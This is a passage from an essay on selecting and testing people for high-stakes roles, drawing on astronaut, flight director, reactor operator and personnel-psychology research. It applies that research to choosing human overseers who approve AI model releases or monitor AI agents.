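Private missions might eventually let researchers study a wider range of people on the same spacecraft, because their passengers go through less selection and training than professional astronauts. Landon and colleagues cite this as a source of risk for the crews. The differences in training would also make it harder to compare passengers with professionals.

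### Winters in Antarctica

Because there are so few astronauts, psychologists often study people in similar isolation. *Predictors of behavior and performance in extreme environments* (Palinkas, Gunderson and colleagues, 2000) analyzed 657 American men who spent a winter in Antarctica between 1963 and 1974. During screening, the men answered questionnaires about their background, personality and social needs. The measures of their later performance were evaluations by peers and supervisors, nominations by crewmates as ideal companions for another winter, and the men's own reports of depressive symptoms.

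This design is better than that of the astronaut studies because the traits were measured before the outcome, and the outcome was more than a selector's opinion. Together, the men's characteristics and the conditions at their stations explained 9% to 17% of the variance in performance, a multiple correlation of 0.30 to 0.41.

A selector could not expect to match the 9% to 17%, because part of it comes from crew size and the harshness of the site, which selection can't change. Also, with at least 13 predictors and a sample of 657, chance alone would explain about 2% of the variance, so a formula fitted to these men would probably do somewhat worse with new ones.

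Military service, low neuroticism, low extraversion, a low desire for affection and low conscientiousness all went with better results on more than one measure. The last three are surprising, since employers, for example, usually want conscientious people. *Personality matters in extremely demanding environments*, a study of volunteers confined to bed, discusses a possible reason. Isolation may give driven people too few chances to meet their social and psychological needs, and the frustration could lead to depressive symptoms and worse performance.

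The finding may not apply to astronauts, who have busy schedules and, according to Musson and colleagues, are considerably more achievement-oriented than Antarctic staff. But it is a useful warning about AI overseers, whose jobs differ. An engineer who waits months for a system to misbehave works in conditions rather like those of a polar winter, while a release officer with a 200-page report due on Friday does not. A developer that used one personality profile for both jobs might choose the wrong person for one of them.

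Low neuroticism is the only trait associated with better results in most of these studies. The case for preferring emotionally stable people is therefore fairly good, though the effect looks modest. The effects of extraversion, openness and conscientiousness depend too much on the setting to carry over to a new profession without new evidence.

### Following astronauts after selection

A 2011 analysis by Musson and Keeton, summarized by Landon and colleagues, compared astronauts' personality scores with more than 15 years of career records from the shuttle era. It is the closest thing to a study that follows astronauts into flight. Astronauts who scored higher in neuroticism waited longer for their first flight, and those who scored higher in openness did fewer spacewalks. No trait was related to the number of flight assignments or to assignment as the person in mission control who talks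 to the crew.

These records mostly show what managers decided, so they don't measure how well someone worked in space. Rose and colleagues found in 1993 that flight assignments were associated mainly with seniority and peers' ratings of competence. Assignments were unrelated to supervisors' ratings or to peers' ratings of group living, which later job analyses identified as very important for long missions. By this measure, an astronaut who was miserable to live with could have had an excellent career, and so could Lisa Nowak before her arrest.

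Landon and colleagues describe research on selection as "severely limited" by the small number of astronauts and the lack of performance data. Space agencies have not released objective data on enough people for a useful analysis. Russian researchers have long collected personality scores from cosmonauts but still can't say what score a candidate needs. Mittelstädt and colleagues say that ESA has too few astronauts for reliable statistics, and that publishing results could identify individuals.

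Failures in flight would be a clearer criterion, but there are hardly any. The Institute of Medicine's *Safe Passage* (2001) found no recent American or Russian mission that had failed because of behavioral problems, although three earlier Soviet missions reportedly ended early for partly psychological reasons. Across 89 shuttle missions, medical staff recorded 34 behavioral signs or symptoms among 508 crew members, mostly anxiety and annoyance. The true number may be higher, because astronauts are reluctant to report them.

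As with the nuclear forces, astronauts' good record doesn't show that selection works, because training, short missions and constant help from the ground could also explain it. Crews also tend to notice and correct their own mistakes before anything fails.

### Choosing crews for Mars

A Mars mission would remove several of those supports. It could last up to three years, with one-way communication delays of more than 20 minutes. According to Landon and colleagues, as of 2022 no agency was testing applicants for the difficulties specific to a Mars mission, such as the delay. Japan's agency came closest, by watching applicants work together for a week in an isolation facility.

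In *When people start getting real*, Landon, Miller and colleagues (2024) developed a six-item survey to measure group living, which crew members fill in about each other during a mission. It covers tidiness with work and personal items, appropriate humor, respect for others' skills, consideration for their preferences, and whether the rater would want to fly with that person again. They tested it on 83 people in 24 crews. Of these people, 23 were on the International Space Station and the rest were in simulated missions lasting 45 to 240 days.

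The survey is still a peer rating, but the raters live with the person and some items describe things they can see. A space agency could compare the results with selection scores. This would take time, because NASA has just 32 active astronauts, and with 23 people only a correlation above about 0.41 would be statistically significant. Simulated missions can provide more participants, although these volunteers know they can leave.

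Pena and Chen used a computer model to simulate crews with different personalities on a long mission (*Exploring team dynamics and performance in extended space missions using agent-based modeling*, October 2025). The PLOS release, *Who should we send to Mars?* (2025), reports that crews with varied personalities may be more resilient. This hypothesis is reasonable, but the result depends on the model's rules for how personality affects behavior. For conscientiousness, Pena and Chen cite its positive correlation with performance in ordinary occupations. The men in Antarctica showed the opposite pattern, so a model built on their data might rank crews differently.

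A separate argument for variety doesn't rely on the simulation. Landon and colleagues warn that a team of uniformly agreeable people risks groupthink, even though agreeableness helps people work together. Likewise, if a developer chose every member of a panel of AI overseers to fit one ideal profile, the overseers' errors would have a shared cause.

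## Qualifying flight directors and reactor operators by simulation

Astronaut selectors mostly try to predict people's behavior from their traits. To qualify the people who run its missions from the ground, NASA relies more on watching them work, first in junior posts on real missions and then in simulations where instructors make things go wrong. US regulators use simulators in a similar way to license nuclear reactor operators, and they publish more about the results.

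### What a flight director can decide

A flight director leads the mission control team in Houston and has authority over how a flight is carried out. NASA expects flight directors "to take any necessary action" to protect the crew, the spacecraft and the mission, its head of flight operations said in CBS News' *Plano Native, Brandon Lloyd 1 Of 4 In NASA's Newest, Elite Flight*. When equipment fails, according to NASA's job announcement for the 2018 class, the flight director assesses the risks of each way to recover, picks the one most likely to protect the crew, vehicle and mission, and explains the choice to the program's managers.

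Flight rules, written before the mission, limit this discretion. Flight directors help write them, so they settle some of the hardest questions months ahead, without time pressure. Flight directors also depend on their specialists. In *The Final Count Down*, Dittemore and Bertels describe how shuttle flight directors polled every controller before a major step and held or aborted it if anyone answered "no go". Any controller could also call for an abort if certain flight rules were broken.

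### Who gets the job

NASA invited applications for its next class in October 2026, in *NASA Opens Applications for Next Class of Flight Directors* (Low, 2026). According to *Apply to be a NASA flight director* (Paul, 2026), applicants need at least a bachelor's degree in science, engineering, computing or mathematics, and ideally work experience in risky, stressful settings. They don't need to have been flight controllers. Training can last more than 16 months.

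NASA chooses flight directors in small classes. It chose six people in 2018, four in 2021 and seven in 2022, which brought the total since 1958 to 108. Five of the 2022 class came from flight operations in Houston, and three of those had each spent more than 1,000 hours in mission control or at a console. The other two were a launch director from a private rocket company and a team leader for NASA's Mars rovers.

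In 2018, software sorted flight director applicants' résumés into three bands by comparing them with a list of competencies. To reach the top band, applicants needed experience in the same or a similar job. So NASA mostly picks people whose colleagues have watched them make fast decisions for years, with results that everyone could see. That record is probably better evidence than any interview. An AI developer could copy this approach only if it had junior posts with similar decisions, such as approving minor updates to a deployed model.

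New flight directors study spacecraft systems, flight control, leadership and risk management before they take charge of a shift. NASA's notices for the 2018 and 2022 classes don't give a pass mark or identify who certifies the flight directors. Flight directors certify the controllers on their teams. Garrett Hehn, one of the 2022 class, said on a NASA podcast that his group of trajectory specialists was so small that every certified member was also an instructor. Instructors in such a small group know a trainee's work well, but they may find it hard to fail a friend.

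Apparently no one has published a study of whether people who score higher in flight director selection or training do the job better. Such a study would be difficult because the three classes total only 17 people, and in a sample that small a correlation must exceed about 0.48 to be statistically significant.

### A simulated Moon landing that ended too early

NASA teaches flight controllers decision making in the classroom, then on simulators that cover part of the job, and finally in full-team simulations, according to *Decision Making Training in the Mission Operations Directorate*. In the shuttle program, controllers trained at consoles connected to a vehicle simulator, and instructors inserted malfunctions to see how they would respond. Launches and landings took the most practice because controllers had only seconds to decide, compared with minutes or hours in orbit.

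In a rehearsal for Apollo 11 on July 5, 1969, for example, instructors simulated a descent to the Moon and made the lander's computer display a 1201 alarm. Steve Bales, the guidance officer, learned that the alarm meant the computer was overloaded. He had no rule for judging whether that was dangerous, so he called for an abort, and Gene Kranz, the flight director, ordered one.

In the debriefing, the simulation supervisor, Richard Koos, told the team that the abort had been a mistake. The computer was dropping minor tasks to keep important ones running, and the guidance, thrusters and displays had kept working. Kranz had Bales's team work out which alarms required an abort. Fifteen days later, alarms 1202 and 1201 appeared during the real landing. Jack Garman, an engineer supporting Bales, had a handwritten list of the codes, and Bales told Kranz to continue.

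Dittemore and Bertels list the categories in which instructors later scored shuttle controllers, including awareness of the whole mission, knowledge of the spacecraft's systems, recognizing and solving problems, use of the console, communication and managing a team. Bales would presumably have scored well on communication, because he reached a clear recommendation quickly, but worse on solving the problem, because the instructors expected controllers to develop several options and he didn't seriously consider continuing. Separate scores are more useful than a single pass or fail, because the trainee can see what to practice.

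The rehearsal showed that the team lacked a rule, which it then wrote, and not that Bales was the wrong person for the job. Simulations can also expose faulty equipment, which an instructor would miss by assuming that every bad outcome was the trainee's fault. In a 1999 session the shuttle's backup software took over as planned, but the simulated vehicle pitched up through more than a full turn before anyone could regain control. Staff reran the session, got the same result and corrected the software on the real shuttles.

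Instructors can find such problems only if people are willing to fail in front of them. Dittemore and Bertels say failures were welcome in training. In a memo published by AVweb, mission operations staff told their colleagues about a simulated shuttle landing that had missed the runway. People are less likely to be this open when a score decides their career, as the Air Force found with its missile exams. But NASA also uses some simulations to evaluate people for certification. During one such session, according to a first-hand account published by Mental Floss, the robotic arm simulator broke down and the arm's team had to pretend they were seeing normal readings.

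Until the late 1980s, the shuttle program had no set standard for certifying controllers and no minimum number of simulations. The people who had watched a controller's simulations therefore relied largely on their own judgment to decide whether the controller was ready.

### How the US licenses reactor operators

In March 1979, a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania and let cooling water escape. One instrument seemed to show that the reactor had too much water, so the operators cut back the emergency supply. About half of the core melted. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission then decided to include simulator exams in operator licensing, according to its *Task I.A.3*.

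The NRC also considered licensing managers, engineers and maintenance staff. Its analysts assumed that this would reduce human error by 2%, a figure based on judgment rather than measurement. The NRC decided against licensing managers, and in 1985 its staff found too little evidence to justify licensing the other groups. An AI developer that tested its on-call engineers but not its executives would make a similar choice. That would leave a large gap at a company like Anthropic, whose chief executive helps decide on releases.

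An applicant for an operator's license has to pass three kinds of test:

- a written exam, with a pass mark of 80%, on topics drawn largely at random from a catalogue of what operators need to know and do
- simulator scenarios, in which a crew deals with a series of faults in a replica of its control room
- a walk-through, in which the applicant performs single tasks, or explains them at the equipment, and answers an examiner's questions

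The scenarios and the walk-through make up the *operating test*. It usually has three to five scenarios, each with at least two *critical tasks*. These are actions essential to bringing the event under control, such as closing off a steam generator with a ruptured tube. The examiners agree in advance on what counts as failing each task, for instance not finishing it before the crew moves on to another procedure.

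A reactor operator's license lasts six years, but operators must keep requalifying. They take continuing training in cycles of up to two years, with a written exam in each cycle and an operating test every year. The plant gives these tests and the NRC inspects them. Operators also need a medical examination every two years. To stay active, they must work at least seven 8-hour shifts or five 12-hour shifts each quarter, and anyone who falls short must spend at least 40 hours on shift under supervision before returning to duty. A release officer gets far less practice, though mock reviews could provide some of what is missing.

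Applicants who fail can try again, after two months the first time and longer after that. The Royal Navy is much stricter with future submarine captains. On its command course, nicknamed Perisher, officers take turns commanding a real submarine in exercises while an instructor stands ready to take over. Those who fail normally lose any chance of command. (Popular accounts disagree about how many do.)

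### What the NRC's 2024 review found

The NRC revised its standard for licensing exams in 2022. The *NUREG-1021 Revision 12 Effectiveness Review* (NRC, 2024) compared 82 exams given under the new standard with exams from 2020 and 2021.

| Measure | Previous standard | Revised standard |
|---|---|---|
| Passed overall | 96.5% | 97.1% |
| Passed the written exam | 97.0% | 97.5% |
| Passed the operating test | 99.6% | 99.7% |
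| Average written score | 90.1% | 89.7% |

Hardly anyone fails the operating test. The NRC counted 883 applicants in 74 of the 82 exams, so all 82 probably had around 980. About three of them failed the operating test, and roughly eight times as many failed the written exam.

Examiners recorded 11 critical errors and 27 significant but less serious ones in 75 operating tests. Unless a few people made most of the critical errors, most applicants who made one still passed. That isn't necessarily too lenient, since crews in a real control room can catch each other's mistakes. But a license doesn't mean the holder did everything essential correctly.

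Like the FBI's low rejection rate for pathogen researchers, a 97% pass rate could reflect either an easy check or well-prepared applicants. Plants train their own applicants and have little reason to put forward someone likely to fail. The figures also leave out anyone who dropped out during training. The NRC could learn more by giving the exam to some trainees halfway through the course. If most passed, the exam would be too easy.

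The audits of individual exams are more informative than the pass rates. NRC staff looked closely at 14 operating tests and found two critical tasks that applicants may have had no way to fail. In one, the crew could not reach the step that marked failure without first completing the task. In the other, failure depended on a reactor instability that the simulator might not have been able to produce. Staff also found six time limits with no clear basis, and the only reason recorded for some was "agreement by management".

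The NRC concluded that examiners were applying the new standard adequately and that the standard had not affected pass rates. In this review, the NRC didn't compare operators' scores with their later work, so the findings can't show that people who do better on the exam run reactors more safely.

The NRC came closest when it searched inspection findings for signs that operators lacked basic knowledge of reactor physics and equipment. It had dropped a separate exam on these fundamentals in 2021, and a formal objection from within the agency led it to track the effects more closely, through 2027. Inspectors made 1,169 findings at nuclear plants from 2021 to 2023. Only 19 concerned training, and staff attributed none of those to weak fundamentals. They identified one relevant event, in December 2022, when a crew withdrew control rods too far and exceeded a limit during startup. But that crew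 had qualified under earlier rules, and a single event couldn't validate or discredit an exam.

Another change let some applicants for senior licenses qualify with less common science degrees, including nursing and automotive technology. All 15 who did so passed, and the NRC saw no harm in the change. It may well be harmless, but 15 passes are weak evidence of that. Even if each such applicant had only an 82% chance of passing, all 15 would pass about one time in 20.

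### Why both systems rely on content validity

NASA and the NRC can't easily check whether their assessments predict how people will perform in serious accidents. Such accidents are too rare, and nobody would let people who failed the exam run a reactor for comparison. Both systems therefore rely mainly on content validity, which is how well a test covers the job. The NRC tests applicants on a sample drawn from a catalogue of what the job requires.

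This is a good argument for technical skills. Someone who can't close off a ruptured steam generator in a simulator shouldn't have to do it in a real plant. But the argument supports a minimum standard better than a ranking, because it gives no reason to think an operator who scored 95% is safer than one who scored 88%. It also has little bearing on later impairment or on betrayal.

Content validity also assumes that people carry what they do in the simulator over to the job. Training experiments can test this assumption, and it doesn't always hold. Ranaudo (2018) points out in *Simulation Can Be Habit Forming* that a habit learned in one setting can interfere with performance in another.

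### Scenarios with a known answer

The instructors had chosen the alarm and knew what it meant, so Koos could tell Bales that the abort was wrong. Bales had to decide without knowing, and aborting was a reasonable way to protect the crew. Instructors who know the answer can easily overestimate how obvious it was.

Sometimes the answer key is wrong. One NRC exam asked what a temperature sensor would display if its circuit broke. The question came from a bank of standard questions and assumed a simplified circuit, but the sensors at that plant responded differently. An applicant who knew the plant well could have lost a mark for answering correctly.

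The hardest questions about AI, such as how much it was speeding up Anthropic's research, have no known answers, so no examiner could grade a release officer's conclusions about them. An examiner could still grade parts of the work, for instance by planting a miscounted survey response in a mock risk report and seeing whether the officer finds it. This would be a useful test of careful reading, but it wouldn't show whether the officer would make the right decision on a sound report with ambiguous results.

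### Expecting trouble

People in a simulator know that something is about to go wrong. A flight controller answering questions for I'm Astronaut's *how long have you worked there and how long did it take* described simulations in which everything fails late in a long shift, while a slight rise in current is a possible sign of fire. The controller added that real operations are "much less dramatic".

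A warning sign is stronger evidence of a fault in the simulator than on a real shift, because faults are more common in the simulator. Suppose a sign appears in 90% of sessions with a serious fault and 5% of sessions without one. If half of all simulator sessions contain a fault, there is a fault about 95% of the time the sign appears. If only one real shift in 1,000 contains a fault, there is a fault about one in every 57 times the sign appears. An engineer who learned in the simulator to stop an AI agent at every such sign would stop many agents that were working properly. After a few months of false alarms, the engineer might start ignoring the sign.

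Simulator scores are therefore a better measure of how well someone diagnoses a fault than of whether they would notice it at 4 a.m. on an ordinary night. Instructors could include long sessions in which nothing happens, or insert a harmless test fault during a real shift without warning. Both would cost more than a normal exam, and the unannounced fault would need careful limits so that it didn't cause an accident.

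### Events nobody scripted

The Three Mile Island operators had trained on a simulator that could not reproduce the conditions they faced in the accident, so they could have passed every scenario it offered and still made the same mistake.

*SimSup's Loop* (Owens and Crocker, 2015) proposes a way to make training depend less on guessing the exact event. Instructors disrupt, in turn, each part of a *control loop*, in which a controller decides what to do, an actuator carries it out, and an observer, such as a sensor, reports the result. Trainees then learn what a false reading or a command that isn't carried out looks like in general. Simulation writers often start instead from a written procedure and design a fault that lets the trainee practice it, but no set of procedures covers everything that can happen in space.

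They used this method for LADEE, a NASA spacecraft that orbited the Moon, and then compared the training scenarios with the problems that actually occurred. They found similarities and argued that the scenarios had prepared the operators. This is encouraging, but the evidence is fairly weak because they judged their own scenarios after the fact and had no comparison group of operators with ordinary training.

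The real alarms during the Apollo 11 landing came from a radar that flooded the computer with useless signals, a fault the instructors had not put into the rehearsal. The rehearsal still helped, because the team had learned to ask whether the computer was doing its essential work. An engineer overseeing AI agents could also practice on general failures, such as a monitor that freezes while an agent keeps running, or a stop command that reaches only some of the agent's copies.

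## Meta-analyses of tests and interviews

Ordinary employers hire many people into the same kind of job, and supervisors rate most of them within a year or two, so these employers can check their selection methods in a way that NASA and the NRC can't. Psychologists have compared such ratings with interview and test scores in well over a thousand studies and pooled the results in *meta-analyses*, which average findings across studies. Apparently nobody has done such a study of people who approve AI models, so the numbers below come from other jobs.

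### From a raw correlation to an estimate

The raw correlation a study finds, called a *validity coefficient*, is usually too low. One reason is that supervisors' ratings are noisy. When two supervisors rate the same employees, their ratings correlate at only about 0.6. Researchers correct for this by dividing the raw correlation by the square root of 0.6.

The other reason is range restriction, which also affected the astronaut studies. To correct for it, researchers need U, the standard deviation of scores among all applicants divided by the standard deviation among the people studied. If r is the correlation among the people studied, the estimate for all applicants is:

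U × r ÷ √(1 + r² × (U² − 1))

For decades, the standard estimate of how well cognitive ability tests (tests of general reasoning) predict job performance came from John Hunter's 1983 analysis of a US government test battery. The average raw correlation between test scores and supervisors' ratings was 0.28. Dividing by √0.6 to correct for the unreliability of the ratings gives 0.36. Hunter put U, the ratio of the standard deviation of applicants' test scores to that of employees' scores, at 1.5. Correcting for this raises the estimate to about 0.50 (Hunter reported 0.51). The two corrections nearly doubled the correlation, and about two-thirds of the increase came from the estimate of U.

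### Why the old corrections were too large

In *Revisiting meta-analytic estimates of validity in personnel selection*, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues (2022) argued that psychologists had been making this second correction wrongly for decades. A researcher can calculate U only if the employer tested its applicants. In about 80% of studies, researchers tested current employees instead. Meta-analysts took U from the few studies that had applicants' scores and applied it to the rest.

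This matters because scores narrow much more in one kind of study than in the other. If an employer hires the top half of applicants on the test itself, the standard deviation among those hired falls to 60% of its original value, so U is 1.67. Suppose instead that the employer hired the top half on an interview, and a researcher tested the staff later. Even if interview and test scores correlate at 0.5, about the highest figure Sackett and colleagues found between different kinds of method, the standard deviation of the test scores falls only to 92%. U is then about 1.09, and using 1.67 would correct for much more narrowing than occurred.

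Hunter's analysis had this problem, since none of the employers had used the test battery to hire. Hunter had no applicants' scores either, and substituted the scores of employees pooled from many jobs. When Sackett and colleagues applied much the same method to a later set of studies of the same battery, they got a U of only 1.06.

When Sackett and colleagues couldn't find a trustworthy value of U, they corrected only for noisy ratings, because they preferred a small underestimate to a large overestimate. The table compares their results with Frank Schmidt and Hunter's 1998 summary, the previous standard. The last column gives the value that the true correlation should exceed in nine out of ten settings.

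| Method | 1998 estimate | 2022 estimate | Exceeded in 90% of settings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structured interview | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.18 |
| Job knowledge test | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.23 |
| Work sample | 0.54 | 0.33 | 0.21 |
| Cognitive ability test | 0.51 | 0.31 | 0.13 |
| Integrity test | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Assessment center | 0.37 | 0.29 | 0.17 |
| Situational judgment test | none | 0.26 | 0.13 |
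| Unstructured interview | 0.38 | 0.19 | −0.01 |
| Conscientiousness questionnaire | 0.31 | 0.19 | about 0 |

In a structured interview, every candidate gets the same job-related questions, and interviewers score the answers on a set scale. In a work sample, candidates do part of the job. In an assessment center, trained assessors rate candidates on several exercises, such as a mock meeting.

Many of the estimates fell by 0.10 to 0.20, though not always because of range restriction. The estimate for work samples fell because a newer meta-analysis replaced a 1974 review. In a 2023 follow-up article, Sackett, Zhang and colleagues raised the estimate for assessment centers to 0.33, because employers mostly use them to choose managers, and ratings of managers' performance are especially noisy.

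Most of the best methods sample the job itself, which fits the way NASA and the NRC use simulations. Experience is a surprisingly weak predictor. Relevant experience before hiring correlates at only 0.07 with later performance, so a long résumé says little on its own. (Max Harms wanted to know how candidates had behaved under pressure, which is a different thing to measure.)

Results also vary widely around these averages. For structured interviews, the middle 80% of settings range from 0.18 to 0.66. Some of this variation probably reflects how well people designed the interviews, so a developer can't assume that a fixed list of questions will achieve the average of 0.42.

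The estimated correlation between cognitive ability and job performance has since fallen further. *A Contemporary Look at the Relationship Between General Cognitive Ability* (2023), which Sackett co-wrote, puts it at 0.22 based on studies from this century. An early version of that analysis suggested that the estimate fell because manufacturing jobs dominated the old data, and employers now care more about teamwork, which reasoning tests predict less well.

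### The critics' case

Critics mostly object to leaving out the range correction. Oh, Le and Roth (2023), in *Revisiting Sackett et al.'s (2022) Rationale Behind Their Recommendation*, pointed out that the range of scores can narrow considerably even among existing staff, for example when an employer hired very few applicants and selected them using something closely related to the test.

Kulikowski (2023), in *It takes more than meta-analysis to kill cognitive ability*, argues that employers select for ability even when they don't test it, because education and interviews partly reflect it. People also tend to end up in jobs that match their ability. Kulikowski adds that the 1998 estimate was for jobs of medium complexity, while the new one combines all jobs. Ones and Viswesvaran (2023), in *A response to speculations about concurrent validities in selection*, note that studies of applicants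 and studies of existing staff find similar raw correlations, which suggests a similar amount of narrowing in the range of scores in both.

Sackett, Berry and colleagues (2023), in *Correcting for range restriction in meta-analysis*, agreed that narrowing can be large and that researchers should correct for it when they have the data, but thought such cases were too uncommon to make up most of the studies in a meta-analysis. In *A reply to commentaries on "Revisiting the design of selection systems"*, they also cited a 1984 review of cognitive ability tests. The raw correlation averaged 0.34 among existing staff, 0.30 when employers tested applicants but ignored the scores, and 0.26 when they used the scores to hire. One would expect this order if hiring on a test narrows the range of its scores. The differences are fairly small, though, and the groups of studies may have differed in other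 ways.

The critics also disagree with each other. Cucina and Hayes, in *Rumors of general mental ability's demise are the next red herring*, doubt that people sort themselves into jobs by ability, because people judge their own ability poorly. They defend Hunter's correction by arguing that government counselors used the battery to advise job seekers, so the relevant pool was the entire workforce. That argument is reasonable for career counseling, but AI developers don't choose their overseers from the entire workforce, so the lower estimates are probably a better guide for them.

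The dispute is still open. In September 2025, several of the critics, including Oh, Ones and Viswesvaran, published *In defence of cognitive ability testing* with Kulikowski, Cucina and colleagues. The outcome may not matter much for choosing overseers, because structured interviews are well ahead of unstructured ones in both the old and the new estimates, and candidates for these posts will mostly be good at reasoning tests anyway.

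### What a correlation of 0.42 buys

Suppose an employer has a large pool of applicants and hires the top 10% by structured interview score. If scores follow a normal curve, the people hired score about 1.755 standard deviations above the mean on average. Their expected performance is then 0.42 × 1.755, or about 0.74 standard deviations above the average applicant's, which is roughly the 77th percentile. The same calculation for an unstructured interview gives 0.33 standard deviations.

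A gain of 0.74 is substantial, but many weak performers would still be hired. About 21% of the people hired would do worse than the average applicant, compared with 50% if the employer chose at random. About 4% would come from the bottom fifth of applicants, compared with 20% under random choice.

A developer that hires 200 labellers benefits from the higher average and can dismiss the weak ones later. When it appoints a single release officer, there is a one-in-five chance that this person is worse than the average applicant, and the developer may never discover the mistake.

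The gain also shrinks when there are few candidates. The best of six averages about 1.27 standard deviations above the mean, which lowers the expected gain from 0.74 to 0.53. If earlier selection has already halved the spread of interview scores among those six, the correlation falls to about 0.23 and the gain to 0.29.

Using several methods together improves prediction. With their new estimates, Sackett and colleagues calculated a validity of 0.61 for combining measures of cognitive ability and conscientiousness with structured interviews, integrity tests, situational judgment tests and questions about past experiences. Leaving out cognitive ability reduced the validity only to 0.56.

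### Integrity tests

Of the methods in the table, integrity tests seem the most relevant to betrayal. They are questionnaires about dishonesty, such as past rule-breaking and attitudes toward theft, or about related traits such as dependability.

The estimate of 0.31 is an average of two results that differ widely. In 1993, Ones and colleagues analyzed 23 studies in which employers had tested applicants and found a raw correlation of 0.25 between test scores and job performance. Sackett and colleagues correct this to 0.44. In 2012, Van Iddekinge and colleagues analyzed 24 such studies and found a correlation of 0.11, or 0.18 after correction. Each analysis covered about 7,000 people. Sackett and another psychologist, Neal Schmitt, tried to explain the difference but couldn't. The 1993 analysis included unpublished data from test publishers, which other researchers can't examine.

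The average of 0.44 and 0.18 may not be a good estimate of anything, so a developer should probably plan on the lower figure. Both figures are correlations with overall job performance, and they don't show how well the tests detect someone who would sabotage a safety evaluation. Because such people are rare, most candidates a test flagged would be innocent. A candidate with bad intentions can also see which answers look honest.

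### What situational judgment tests measure

A *situational judgment test* describes situations from a job and asks about possible responses. In a question for a release officer, an engineer might report two hours before a planned release that one safety test ran on an older version of the model. The options might include delaying the release, repeating the test overnight, and going ahead and noting the problem in the file.

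A report published by the National Academies Press describes situational judgment tests as a method that can measure many different things, including job knowledge, teamwork, leadership and personality. Despite their name, they don't necessarily measure a trait called judgment, and two tests with the same format may measure very different things.

Most of these tests score only the choice of response. Rockstuhl and colleagues (2015) had people think aloud while answering and used the results to design a measure of how people interpret the situation. A measure like this would suit overseers. Stanislav Petrov's main achievement in 1983 was to judge correctly that the alert was false, and a test limited to how an officer should respond to a confirmed attack would not have measured that ability.

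Test designers also have to decide which answers earn points. They usually ask experts, but they can instead use a theory or data on which answers good performers gave. Using data would require hundreds of overseers whose performance is already known. Asking experts is more practical, but it works only for questions on which they agree, and those questions leave out much of what makes the job difficult.

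### Faking and coaching

Situational judgment tests ask either what a person *should* do or what the person *would* do. The "would" version seems closer to real behavior, but it invites candidates to describe themselves as better than they are. In the meta-analysis that Sackett and colleagues used, both versions had a corrected validity of 0.26, based on 96 studies of the "should" version and 22 of the "would" version.

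In a real admissions process, researchers randomly assigned 2,184 medical college applicants to a situational judgment test that asked either what they would do or what they should do (*The Effects of Response Instructions on Situational Judgment Test Performance and Validity*). The two versions produced no important difference in scores, although earlier studies in which little was at stake had found differences. Perhaps applicants who want a place answer both questions with what they think they should do.

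If so, a high score shows that a candidate knows what a good overseer would do. This is useful, because someone who doesn't know is unlikely to do it. But the score is only weak evidence of whether the candidate would delay a release while the chief executive is waiting for it.

*Situational judgment tests* (Lievens, Peeters and Schollaert, 2008) lists faking, practice and coaching as possible weaknesses of these tests. Coaching would be a particular problem in selecting release officers, because the few qualified people mostly know each other and the questions could circulate after one round of appointments, much as the answers to the missile exams did.

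### Recent reviews

There is a lot of research on situational judgment tests, but it is scattered. Kepes, Keener and colleagues (2024), in *An Integrative, Systematic Review of the Situational Judgment Test Literature*, mapped 524 documents and found six clusters, including medicine, personnel selection and teacher assessment. They recommend that disciplines share more knowledge with each other.

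Medical selection is probably the closest of these to choosing overseers, because it selects professionals whose mistakes can kill people. *Situational judgement test validity for selection* (2020) pools 26 studies and finds an average correlation of 0.32 between test scores and outcomes related to interpersonal performance at work. Encouragingly, the correlations were higher for selecting qualified doctors than for selecting students. But about 96% of the variation between studies reflected real differences rather than chance, so the average is a poor guide to how well a new test would work. The reviewers judged the studies to be at moderate risk of bias and called for better measures of how doctors usually behave at work.

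Single-response situational judgment tests are easier to write than the usual kind because they don't need several plausible options. Each item describes one incident, including what somebody did, and asks people to evaluate it. Martín-Raugh, Gallegos and colleagues (2025), in *The Validity of Single-Response Situational Judgment Tests*, pooled 20 samples with 3,685 people and found a correlation of 0.18 with job performance, or 0.20 after correction. Most of the studies took place in laboratories with little at stake, where people have less reason to fake their answers. A developer could base such items on real release decisions.

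### Tests of reasoning and decision-making

Cucina and Hayes report that tests of logical reasoning, in which people decide what follows from a set of facts, correlate much more strongly with scores on work simulations than with supervisors' ratings. The raw correlations were 0.46 and 0.17, and the corrected ones were 0.60 and 0.27.

Part of this gap may be an artifact, because the simulations tested knowledge of procedures as well as performance, and people who are good at tests may have done well on both. But relationships were also strong in military studies where observers watched people do practical tasks. In one dataset, cognitive ability correlated at 0.49 with hands-on performance and 0.27 with supervisors' ratings.

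Checking a risk report for gaps in its argument is more like a logic test than most jobs are. So it seems reasonable to give candidates for release officer a demanding reasoning test, preferably based on the kind of documents they will review. The test could rule out people who miss obvious errors, but it would be less useful for ranking finalists who all reason well.

The Adult Decision-Making Competence battery tests judgment more directly. Wändi Bruine de Bruin, Andrew Parker and Baruch Fischhoff introduced it in 2007. It checks, for example, whether people:

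- give consistent answers when the wording of a problem changes
- ignore costs they can no longer recover
- apply decision rules correctly
- are about as accurate as they are confident

They gave the battery to 360 adults and also asked them about bad outcomes they had experienced, from missing a flight to declaring bankruptcy. People with higher scores reported fewer of these outcomes. The correlation was about 0.3, and some of it remained after they controlled for cognitive ability.

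This is some of the better evidence that a test of judgment is related to real decisions. But people reported their own outcomes at about the same time as they took the test, and hardship can cause a missed payment or an eviction however well someone decides. The sample was also far more varied than a shortlist of senior researchers, so the correlation would probably be lower among overseers. The part on confidence seems most relevant, because an approver has to know how uncertain a conclusion is. Forecasting records measure the same skill on real events.

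### Everyday ratings and grave decisions

Nearly all the estimates in this field depend on supervisors' ratings of ordinary work. Sackett and colleagues concede that these ratings may miss important parts of performance, and point out that the ratings make up most of the evidence on both sides of their dispute. Researchers often don't record what the supervisors were asked to consider.

Which selection method looks best can depend on whether the methods are compared using the same people and the same measure of performance. In separate meta-analyses using the old corrections, cognitive ability tests had a validity of 0.51 and assessment centers 0.37. In studies where the same people took both and were judged on the same performance measure, the order reversed: ability tests had a validity of 0.22 and assessment centers 0.44. Sackett and colleagues explain that the ability studies had mostly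 measured how well people did their tasks, while the assessment center studies had used a broader definition of performance.

Psychologists also distinguish typical performance, which is how well people work over months, from maximum performance, which is how well they work for a short time when trying their hardest. Supervisors' ratings mostly reflect typical performance. Noticing a misbehaving agent on a quiet night also depends on typical performance, so the ratings have some relevance to an engineer on call. Deciding whether to approve a dangerous model is closer to maximum performance, with added pressure from money and from colleagues who want the model approved.

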